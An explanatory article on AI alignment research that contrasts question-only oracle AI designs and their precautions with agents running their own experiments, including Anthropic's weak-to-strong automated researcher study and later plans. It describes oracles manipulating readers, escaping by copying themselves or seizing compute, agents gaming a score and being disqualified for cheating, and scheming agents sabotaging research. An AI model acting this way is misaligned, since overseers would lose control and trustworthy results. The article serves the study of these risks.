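# Letting AI Alignment Researchers Run Their Own Experiments Instead of Only Answering Questions

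## What did "no action" mean for an oracle AI, and why was it required?

An oracle AI is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. A person reads its answers and decides what to do about them. The AI can't move a robot arm, spend money or send an email. Researchers were discussing such systems by the mid-2000s, hoping to get useful work out of a machine far more intelligent than its makers without giving it the power to act.

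Some researchers wanted to use an oracle for AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour, goals and values match what people intend. Alignment researchers now hand much of their work to AI, though not to oracles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers already automate large parts of their safety and oversight work with AI systems. Current plans for automated alignment research go further and have the AI write code, run experiments on other AI models and use the results to choose what to try next. The no-action rule, which requires an oracle to do nothing but answer questions, forbids all of this.

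The standard statement of the rule is in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason to think that AI could not exceed human intelligence. A machine much smarter than humans would have great power to direct the future, possibly toward flawed goals, and making its goals safe had turned out to be harder than people expected. So they looked at limiting what the machine could do instead. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

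### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Nick Bostrom, who suggested the name "oracle AI", later compared the design with several others in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises his scheme. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. For example, an oracle asked for a malaria vaccine would reply with a design. A genie ordered to end malaria would make the vaccine, distribute it and stop. A sovereign with a standing aim of improving human health might choose malaria as its next project without anyone mentioning it. An AI that did an ordinary office job without waiting for instructions would also count as a sovereign.

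Bostrom thought the designs could ultimately achieve much the same things, because each could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle that gives step-by-step instructions to an obedient reader comes close to being a genie. The designs differ in how people keep control. Bostrom pointed out that if an operator means to lock a genie up securely, it may be better to limit its access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

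Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this whole discussion had overlooked a safer option, which he called "tool" AI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 critique of an organisation that worked on safe AI, gives the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences of A and the alternatives that also scored well.

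The essay *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a request to prevent human suffering. The calculation might produce two plans, one that kills everybody and one that cures all diseases. A tool lists both, and a person can reject the first.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracle of 2012. He complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed an oracle is an agent in a box, with a goal of its own that people must contain. A tool would have no such goal and so no reason to deceive anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, had already argued that even a question-answering AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it must plan how to acquire knowledge and pick a good answer out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that ordinary software routinely searches through options without having goals.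 The essayist Gwern Branwen later argued that tools would tend to turn into agents. A designer who is unsure whether Karnofsky or Yudkowsky is right has reason to plan for the worse case, as the 2012 precautions do.

### The precautions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the oracle might be much cleverer than its operators and might have the wrong goals. No single barrier would be enough against such a machine, so they considered several.

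Physical confinement means keeping the hardware in one isolated place and letting nothing in or out except questions and answers. It is meant to stop the AI from escaping. A machine with a network connection might copy itself to other computers, and rules about questions and answers would not restrict a copy running elsewhere.

The oracle should also have no manipulators, meaning devices it controls that affect the outside world beyond what is needed to deliver an answer. Examples include a robot arm, a valve in a chemical plant, and a laboratory instrument. Without manipulators, a human would have to agree to help carry out any plan the oracle came up with.

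That leaves persuasion as the oracle's main way out, so operators should ask narrow questions and prefer those whose answers they can check. An oracle asked for the factors of a large number has little room to mislead, because anyone can multiply the factors together to check them. If it were asked how a country should govern itself, it could reply with a long, persuasive essay that readers had no comparable way to test, and they might act on it for years before discovering what was wrong with it.

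The last of these precautions is that the operators reset the oracle to its starting state after each answer, so that it carries no memory or plan from one question to the next. An oracle that kept its memory could learn which arguments work on which operator, or give an answer that steers people toward later asking a question that suits it better.

### Why accuracy could lead to a grab for resources

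The reset was also meant to deal with a less obvious danger, that an oracle might seek resources to make its answers more accurate. If its designers rewarded it only for accuracy, and it pursued accuracy without limit, it would have a reason to acquire more computing power and data, and to get around anyone who objected. *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the goal of having correct beliefs would lead an oracle to acquire computing power. The oracle would not need to be malicious or to want power for its own sake. This is a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to acquire resources and keep its options open.

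Resetting an oracle might discourage it from seizing extra hardware. Suppose the seizure takes effort *c* and then improves the oracle's score by *g* on each of *n* later questions. The seizure is worthwhile if *n* × *g* is greater than *c*. If operators wipe the oracle after every answer and its goal covers only the current question, *n* is zero, so the effort gains it nothing.

The argument has two weak points. First, a single very hard question might justify seizing resources if the oracle had enough time and some means of doing so. The reset does not prevent this, so confinement and the absence of manipulators must. Second, a reset erases the oracle's memory but does not change its goal. If training had produced an oracle that cared about the accuracy of all its future answers, including those it would give after a reset, *n* would be large again. The designers would need to know the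 oracle's actual goal, and much of the appeal of building an oracle was that they would not need to know this.

### An answer is still an action

These measures don't stop an oracle from affecting the world, because its purpose is to give answers that people act on. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) warned in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through the content of their answers.

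The incentive to influence the world can arise without any wish to escape. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) considers a question-answering system whose only goal is to be correct, in a setting where traders factor its answers into their decisions. If the system predicts that a price will fall and traders believe it, they sell, which makes the price fall and the prediction come true. In the paper's diagrams, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another runs from the state of the world to the system's reward. Together, these links give the system both the incentive and the ability to influence the world, for example by issuing a self-fulfilling prophecy.

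The remedy is to choose at random, for each question, whether people read the system's answer. If they do, the system earns no reward that depends on how the world turns out. It earns that reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it can't use the answer to influence the world when it has an incentive to.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a related design, the counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives a formal version, in which the oracle is an agent whose every possible action *a* is to display the text *a* on a screen. It plans in an imaginary world where people always see a blank screen. Its reward is *R*(*a*₀, *s*₂) = *qual*(*a*₀, *ques*(*s*)(*s*₂)). Here *a*₀ is the answer, *s*₂ is the state of the imaginary world two time steps later, *ques*(*s*) is the question, treated as a function that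 reads off the property asked about, and *qual* measures how well the answer matches that property. Nobody in the imaginary world sees *a*₀, so the answer cannot change *s*₂, and the oracle can score well only by predicting accurately.

Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed a problem with this method. If people who face a blank screen routinely consult a second oracle, the first oracle's prediction describes a world shaped by the second one's answer, which makes the prediction hard to interpret.

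For an oracle AI, "no action" was shorthand for no action except giving answers to a human reader. Researchers spent years trying to make even that safe.

### Asking an oracle about AI safety

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom already wanted to ask an oracle about AI safety. Ideally, it would produce a design for "friendly" AI, then the term for an AI whose goals are in harmony with human ones, and the design would be simple enough for people to check. Both conditions follow from the precautions. If the design were brilliant but enormous, the operators would have to trust the machine when they had least reason to. They could check a short design line by line, even if they could never have come up with it themselves.

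Contributors to the SL4 mailing list discussed the same idea in December 2005, in a thread that included the message *Re: Passive AI*. One thought that an oracle would probably make a friendly-AI project less risky if sufficiently moral and cautious researchers built and used it in secret. Someone replied that it might be hard to put the right people in charge of the questions, but that any other route to advanced AI would have the same problem. Karnofsky expected a general-purpose tool AI to help so much with friendly AI that earlier theory about it would become moot. He also hoped it would let people safely test a proposed goal by experiment before building it into an agent.

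Some researchers still hold this hope. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper, proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would help human researchers, including those working on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Bengio and colleagues also included the use of non-agentic systems as guardrails among the research priorities they set out in Singapore in 2026.

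### Models, agents and sandboxes

The 2012 work on oracle AI was about a machine that nobody had built. AI systems now have more clearly defined parts, and most of the terms below follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as a reply. Developers train it by running it on examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, rather than writing most of its rules by hand. The first and most expensive stage, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of data. Developers then fine-tune the model on additional data to suit it to a task or make it more useful in general. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

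To find out whether any of this worked, researchers use benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One popular benchmark measures how reliably models complete software tasks that take a human professional seconds, minutes or hours. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to behaviour outside the test, and developers sometimes raise a score without improving what the test is meant to measure.

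An agent is an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its surroundings, for instance by creating files or taking actions on the web, with little or no human oversight. A model in a chat window works much like an oracle, but the same model becomes an agent when a program runs whatever code it writes and feeds the output back to it.

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where they may have no internet access and limited permission to read or change files. Like the oracle's box, a sandbox isolates the AI, but it lets the agent act inside and is meant to keep the consequences from reaching outside systems. The 2012 box let out only answers, and the oracle had nothing to do inside it except produce them.

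### Three restrictions in one rule

The no-action rule combines three restrictions, each of which guards against something different. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom did not divide the rule this way, but their design contains all three.

Review before effect, also called keeping a human in the loop, means that an output changes nothing until a person has read it and chosen to act on it. If an oracle recommends a higher dose of chlorine for a town's water, the dose stays the same until an engineer has reviewed the recommendation and turned the valve. This protection depends on how well the reader can judge the output. *Superintelligence 15* points out that a genie that describes its plans before carrying them out may be unknowingly wrong about what people value, and so may leave out of its summary the detail that would have alarmed them.

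The no-feedback restriction keeps the system from seeing the consequences of one output before it produces the next. If an oracle suggests a recipe for fine-tuning a model to be more honest, and researchers try it without success, the oracle does not receive that result. It answers the next question in the same state as it answered the first. This prevents the oracle from learning to manipulate people by trial and error, but it also removes the ordinary benefits of trial and error. Operators can describe the failure in a new question, but then a person decides what to tell the oracle. A design for a safe AI is a complex plan, and Karnofsky observed in his critique of plans for friendly AI that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

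An oracle also has no resources of its own. If asked to forecast an election, it uses only the computer and data its operators have given it. It cannot rent more servers or pay for a new poll, and can only say in its answer that a poll would help. This restriction blocks the most direct way for an AI pursuing accuracy to seize more computing power. The opposite arrangement is a resource grant, in which people give an AI computing power, storage, credentials and tool access for its work.

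Designers can loosen one of these restrictions and keep the others, as Karnofsky was willing to do in 2012. His tool would treat its data set as fixed and explain to people why it suggested collecting more, but he allowed that it might have a few safe, pre-approved actions for gathering data, such as Google queries. People could also let the tool skip a particular step of human review once they had seen that step work as intended. A genie with a preview function would have considerable resources but would still be subject to review before effect. An agent that runs experiments in a sandbox is granted resources and sees the result of each attempt before it makes the next. Whether it still works under review before effect depends on what counts as an effect, because its code has already run by the time anyone reads the report.

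## How does an AI alignment researcher run its own experiments?

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a detailed account of AI agents doing alignment research largely on their own. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem, computing power and a way to get their results scored. Each copy was an automated alignment researcher, which proposes alignment ideas, runs experiments on them and uses the results to choose what to try next. Within five days the agents had a method that scored about four times as high as the best result two human researchers had reached in a week.

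### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers steer today's models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) examines what would happen when they can't. If a model much more capable than its raters wrote a million lines of complicated code, the raters couldn't reliably tell whether the code followed their instructions or was safe to run, and training would reinforce their mistakes.

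Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by using a small AI model to represent the human supervisor and a much larger one to represent the AI that is smarter than its supervisor. The small model labeled a set of examples, many of them incorrectly, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model on those labels.

The student might learn to copy its teacher's errors, but a large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training. If it can write complicated code, it probably also has some idea of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to show it which task people want done. In the 2023 experiments, the large models nearly always did better than their teachers, though by very different amounts. When a teacher about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between the teacher's performance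 and its own full ability. That rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own confident predictions. The large models usually closed only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. Anthropic's agents worked on a version of this harder task.

Having a small model supervise a large one is easier than the real problem of people supervising a superhuman model in at least two ways, as Burns and colleagues acknowledged. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily learn to reproduce a human rater's mistakes. Large models have had no comparable practice at imitating small ones. They have also read plenty of human-level work on their tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to read. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution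 Shifts* (2025) adds that people may have to judge unfamiliar kinds of data, which would make their supervision even weaker.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues also introduced the score that the agents tried to raise. Calculating it takes three measurements on the same test: the accuracy of the weak teacher, the accuracy of the strong model after some method has trained it with the teacher's help, and the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. The last of these is the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out the formula for performance gap recovered, or PGR, which amounts to:

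PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time and the strong model would do so 80% of the time after training on correct labels. The gap is 20 percentage points. A method that brings the strong model to 79.4% recovers 19.4 of those points, for a PGR of 0.97. One that brings it to 64.6% scores 0.23. The score is 0 if the strong model only matches the teacher and negative if it does worse. PGR measures the share of the gap recovered, not accuracy, so the model with a PGR of 0.97 still picks the wrong reply about one time in five. Training it on correct labels instead would have raised its accuracy by only 0.6 points.

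Few alignment problems can be measured with a number like this. Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 studies, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", and that automated alignment research as a whole is one of them. But he pointed out that PGR can measure progress on some parts of it, including weak-to-strong training. An agent can work on those parts without anyone having to judge whether its ideas are good.

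Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, which researchers have only because they test on tasks that people can already judge. The experiment stands in for humans supervising an AI whose work they can't evaluate. In that situation, there would be no ceiling to measure against.

### What the agents had to work with

Wen and colleagues used two small, openly available models. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has about half a billion weights, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has about four billion. The teacher does better than guessing but much worse than the student could, which leaves a wide performance gap to recover. Because the models are small, each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours, so an agent can test an idea in a morning.

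The experiments used three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the chat task, the model decided which of two replies was better. In the mathematics and coding tasks, it decided whether a solution was correct. Each task had one set of test questions that resembled the training data and another that came from a different source or was harder. The agents did their research on the chat task. Wen and colleagues used the mathematics and coding tasks only to check the finished methods, because the agents kept finding ways to get the answers on those tasks without using the teacher or the student's own knowledge.

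Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the student on all the teacher's labels. Another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about, a third relies on the student's own judgements before any training, and the last trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher label better. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task.

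Each agent then got its own sandbox, with code for training and running models and working copies of the methods the humans had tuned. It could post findings to a forum that all nine agents read, save its code to a shared store, and download other agents' code. Wen and colleagues kept the important records outside the sandboxes so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident. They launched experiments and tracked them on a dashboard.

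The sandboxes did not contain the correct labels for either the training or the test examples. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the correct answers and returned a PGR. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues had considered a cap, but found that only a very tight one, of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, did much to stop the agents from gaming the score.

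Anthropic gave each agent a deliberately vague starting point, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), its plain-language account of the study. One agent's prompt suggested using interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another's suggested changing how much weight each training example carries. Anthropic let the agents choose their own ideas, experiments and order of work because fixed workflows had made earlier versions perform worse.

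The starting points made a large difference. Wen and colleagues also ran nine agents without them, and sorted every idea the agents proposed into eleven kinds of method to see how varied the research was. These agents soon concentrated on a few kinds, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human score, but they improved more slowly and finished with a lower score than agents that each had their own starting point.

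### Once around the loop

In the experiment loop, an agent repeatedly proposes a method, runs it and reads the score. One of the simplest methods the agents found is called MDL Curriculum. An agent deciding how to weight the training examples might suspect that the teacher's most confident labels are also its most accurate. It can't check this directly because it has no correct labels, but it can write a program that trains the student twice on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then three times on all of them. The second stage makes smaller adjustments to the student so that the doubtful labels don't undo what it has learned.

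The agent runs the program in its sandbox and has the trained student answer the test questions. It sends the answers to the server, which returns a PGR score. MDL Curriculum scored 0.68. The agent can then remove parts of the method one at a time to see which matter, post what it has learned to the forum, and decide what to try next. The agents did a lot of this pruning. Their methods grew more complicated early on, but later the scores kept rising while the methods stayed about equally complex.

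A bad PGR may mean that the idea was wrong or that the training run failed for some technical reason. An agent that reads the training logs can tell which and, if the run failed, fix the settings and test the same idea again.

### The scores

After five days and 800 total hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task, compared with 0.23 for the humans. Computing and model usage cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. Such costs are no longer unusual. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents started from the same student model and spent 104 hours and about $12,000 turning it into a general-purpose assistant. Their model outscored the vendor's own version 48.2 to 47.9 on a set of tests the agents didn't know existed.

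The comparison with the two humans doesn't establish that Claude has better ideas than an alignment researcher. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* objects that people might have beaten the agents if they had run the same number of experiments. This is plausible, since the humans put in 14 person-days at most and only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the humans' code. The comparison does show how much a laboratory can get done in a week for $18,000, and by that measure the agents' ability to run more experiments is a real advantage. Anthropic similarly argues that agents without "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work, may be able to make up for it by trying a great many ideas cheaply.

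The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works. The agents had unlimited submissions, so they could keep whatever happened to do well on those particular test questions. Wen and colleagues concede that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. A fairer check would be to test the method on a task it wasn't developed for.

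Wen and colleagues applied two of the best chat methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting only the settings. The top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Even the lower score was about double what the humans' methods had achieved, so the agents had found something that worked beyond chat. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It depended heavily on the student's judgements before training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

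### A method that worked on small models only

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic had released as a product. EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task, tries to work out when to believe the teacher and when to believe the student.

The AI researcher begins by asking the student, before any training, which of two replies is better. It asks in several wordings, with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the student favors each reply. The student's opinion is probably worth something if it stays much the same each time, and probably not if it changes with the wording.

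The method then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples. It can't count the errors without correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's labels most likely, given the student's predictions and each model's confidence.

Finally it combines the two opinions using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, while the teacher says B. If the method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better becomes:

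(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The method changes the teacher's label of B to a 73% probability of A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give 31%, and B would remain the more likely label. The student trains on these corrected labels and becomes more accurate. The method then uses the student's new predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, corrects the labels and repeats the training. This process is a form of expectation–maximisation, a common statistical technique, which gives the method the first half of its name.

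On Sonnet 4, the best version of EM Posterior improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the start of the method, where the underlying model showed almost no preference when asked to choose between replies. Without a preference to combine with the teacher's label, Bayes' rule adds little. If the student gives A a 50% chance, and the teacher picks B and is right 60% of the time, the corrected label is 60% B, which is the same as relying on the teacher alone.

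They suspect they asked the question badly, because they had the model answer with a single letter and didn't try letting it reason first. That may be right, but they haven't shown it. They also conclude, more broadly, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents were working with.

Accounts of this trial differ on which method was tested on Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method's results vanished in production. But Wen and colleagues identify the tested method as EM Posterior, not the one that scored 0.97. The trial is evidence that a high score on two small models may not carry over to a large one, but it doesn't show how the top method would have done.

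### What is left of the no-action rule

The agents worked without the no-feedback restriction. They depended on seeing how each attempt turned out, and each learned from the other eight agents' results as well as its own. The 2012 precautions would have required wiping the agents' memory between attempts, but nobody did this. The forum and the code store existed to carry knowledge from one experiment to the next.

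The agents also had a grant of computing power, storage and unlimited access to the scoring server, and they decided which experiments to use it for. People still decided whether to provide the grant and what its purpose was.

People had to approve the agents' work only before it was used outside the experiment. Within the experiment, agents could run programs and post findings without approval, so a mistaken claim on the forum could mislead several agents before anyone at Anthropic had read it. But the agents' methods couldn't change a Claude model that the public uses unless people decided to try them there. The Sonnet 4 trial happened because Wen and colleagues picked a method and adapted it themselves.

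People also made most of the other large decisions. They chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and gave each agent its starting point. Afterwards they inspected the results and disqualified entries that involved cheating. Wen and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting away from proposing and carrying out ideas and toward designing good tests, which people did in this study.

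The final review protects better when people can follow what they are reviewing, as with an oracle's answers. So far they can, and Wen and colleagues say that understanding and checking the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. They don't expect this to last if developers reward agents for scores alone, so they suggest also training agents to make their work easy to understand.

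A later Anthropic system puts some of the review back into the experiment loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner require each agent to write a short paper describing its method before it trains anything, and a monitor must approve the code before the run can start. The monitor and the agents all use Claude Opus 4.8.

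## How much autonomy do published plans give AI alignment researchers?

Published plans for automated alignment research give AI some of the decisions in a research project, but they differ over which ones, and some describe how capable the AI should be without saying what it may decide. A project of this kind involves six decisions: setting the question, choosing the experiments, approving runs, controlling the computing budget, judging the results and acting on them. When people consult an oracle, which only answers questions, they make all six decisions themselves. The agents in Anthropic's April 2026 study could start a training run without asking anyone, but in the company's later system, an AI monitor had to approve the code first.

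### A minimal viable product for alignment

An early version of the idea appears in *alignment mvp* (2022), which Jan Leike wrote while he worked on alignment at OpenAI. In business, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's MVP was an AI aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, so that people could use it to align more capable systems. He thought people might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided, but might still manage to build an AI that could help them finish.

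Leike didn't think this AI would have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster and try many things in parallel, and people would only have to pick out its good ideas, which he considered much easier than coming up with them. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future model would look like, and then the best of a million. The field had more promising projects than people to work on them, and automation would let an organisation get more alignment research done by spending money on computing power.

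All of this depends on people being able to recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from an AI they trust. Leike pointed out that people who can't do this won't be able to adopt good proposals from human researchers either. That is true, but sampling a million ideas makes the problem worse, because the more candidates a reviewer chooses among, the more likely they are to pick one that is convincing but wrong.

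Leike's MVP could have been close to an oracle. He wrote that it would not need to interact with the real world or the open internet. The only division of labour he spelled out was that the AI would make proposals and people would evaluate them. He also hoped to automate writing code, but didn't say who would run the code. Readers have to infer who would make most of the six decisions.

In 2023 OpenAI turned the idea into a large project called Superalignment. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the plan. A team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever would try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team would first build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of human-level ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the project 20% of its computing power, but dissolved the team in 2024.

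"Human-level" describes an AI researcher's abilities but leaves open how much autonomy it has, because human researchers have very different amounts of freedom. A new hire may need a manager's approval for every large training run, while the head of a laboratory decides how to spend its budget.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI's next plan used job titles that suggest a level of autonomy. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

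OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Such an intern might spend three days comparing ways of training a model to admit mistakes, but a person would have chosen the topic and would decide whether to try the winning method on a larger model.

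OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward the 2028 researcher, which would work "under human supervision" on both deep learning and alignment. Supervision rules out complete independence, but it could mean approving each experiment or reading a weekly summary.

The 2028 system is also a general AI researcher that could be used for alignment, whereas the Superalignment team set out to build an alignment researcher. Leike warned in 2022 that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, because the daily work in both fields is much the same. He considered this a main downside of his proposal, but thought it might not matter because companies would probably automate machine-learning research at about the same time anyway.

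### Doing the research without taking over

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" to mean AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This is stricter than Leike's definition, which only required the AI to accelerate the research.

Carlsmith argues that people should aim to build an alignment MVP instead of trying to align a superintelligence by themselves. He thinks an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If so, anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build an MVP, and could then finish the job with its help. People might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided. Carlsmith expects that developers could still fail because they ran out of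 time or put too little money, staff and computing power into the work.

Carlsmith distinguishes the alignment MVP from what he calls hand-off, the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. An AI could do all the research while people kept checking it. The checking wouldn't necessarily slow the research down, because people could evaluate the work as it came out and step in only when they found a problem. Carlsmith thinks people could in principle keep doing this even with AI researchers well above human level.

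How long people can keep checking AI researchers' work depends on the kind of research. If the goal is to raise a number such as PGR, anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary experiments take more judgement, though Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating them. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it. So he would automate experimental work first and have the AIs doing it test ways of supervising conceptual work.

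### Levels of automation

Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton sort automated safety research into four levels by what people still check. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* uses these levels to describe what AI companies do. At the first and least automated level, people design the overall method for making an AI safe, and AI fills in details, such as describing what each part of a neural network responds to. At the second, the AI designs the method and people judge it by experimental results. At the third, people also read the AI's reasoning and examine the experiments it designed. At the fourth, people rely on the AI's own assessment of whether it is right and don't check its results.

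These levels are more precise than "human-level researcher" or "under human supervision", but Irving, Korbak and Hilton think one of them is less distinct than it looks. Suppose an agent tries a thousand ways of training a model and submits the one that does best on a test of honesty. The score is reassuring only if people have good reason to think the test would still expose a dishonest model after such a search. For that, they must understand how the agent, its research environment and the test work together. By then they have in effect designed a safety method themselves, with the agent's search as one part, and they should examine it as closely as any other method that people design.

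So people still have to argue that the whole arrangement is safe, even if they give the agent more freedom. That argument may also support an arrangement with less freedom. A more limited agent might run on a weaker model and would be easier to contain.

Transformer placed the companies' existing automation, including Anthropic's agents for auditing new models, at the least automated level. The agents in the April 2026 study were a step further along, because they devised the training methods themselves and the methods were judged by a score. Wen and colleagues then read and checked the methods, which is part of the level after that.

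The most automated level corresponds to what the safety researcher Joshua Clymer and colleagues call deference, in which developers accept that a system is safe because AI advisers they have reason to find credible tell them so. Clymer has since made it his goal for AI agents to safely replace human safety researchers. Deference doesn't require letting an AI run experiments, or vice versa. An agent could run every experiment in a project while people fully checked the results, or people could run all the experiments themselves and then accept an AI's verdict on what the results meant.

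### From research assistant to grant recipient

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed division of labour. It describes a chain of AI agents in which each helps people to align the next. Agent 5, for instance, would work with human researchers on evidence about whether Agent 6 is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The evidence goes into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that Agent 6 isn't scheming. If that likelihood is high enough, Agent 6 goes into use and joins the work on Agent 7. The chain has to start with an agent that isn't scheming, because a scheming one could sabotage the research on its successors.

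Early on, people set the targets and broad research directions. The agents try to improve alignment scores, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite the April 2026 study as an example of this work. People judge whether a result is likely to hold outside the experiment and whether an agent has raised a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. They also combine the evidence into the safety assessment.

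Even at this stage, the agents make more decisions than a list of their tasks would suggest. An agent assigned to provoke bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to set up situations that might provoke them. It then interprets what the model did and decides how to present it. If it looks only for lies and reports finding none, the person writing the safety assessment may take this as evidence that the model behaves well in general, even though the agent never looked for sabotage.

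Later, the agents invent whole lines of research and the measures that go with them. Bowkis and colleagues give the examples of weak-to-strong generalisation and PGR, which people had to devise before Anthropic's agents could start work. The agents also write more and more of the safety assessments, which may come to rely on concepts that people don't recognise. People evaluate the work, set its broad direction and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a research grant. They describe this programme to criticise it, because they think it could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is scheming.

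### Who decides what

The table compares these plans with Anthropic's April 2026 study. "Open" means that the plan's account of who does what leaves the decision unsettled.

| Plan or system | Sets the question | Chooses experiments | Approves a run | Controls the computing budget | Judges the result | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment MVP, as proposed in 2022 | Open | Open | Open | Open | People, perhaps with AI help | People, by implication |
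| Anthropic's study, April 2026 | People | Agents | Nobody, for individual runs | People grant it, agents spend it | A scoring server, then people | People |
| OpenAI's research intern | People | People choose which ideas to pursue | Open | People decide whether to scale up | People | People |
| Early automation | People | Agents, within directions people set | Open | Open | People | Open |
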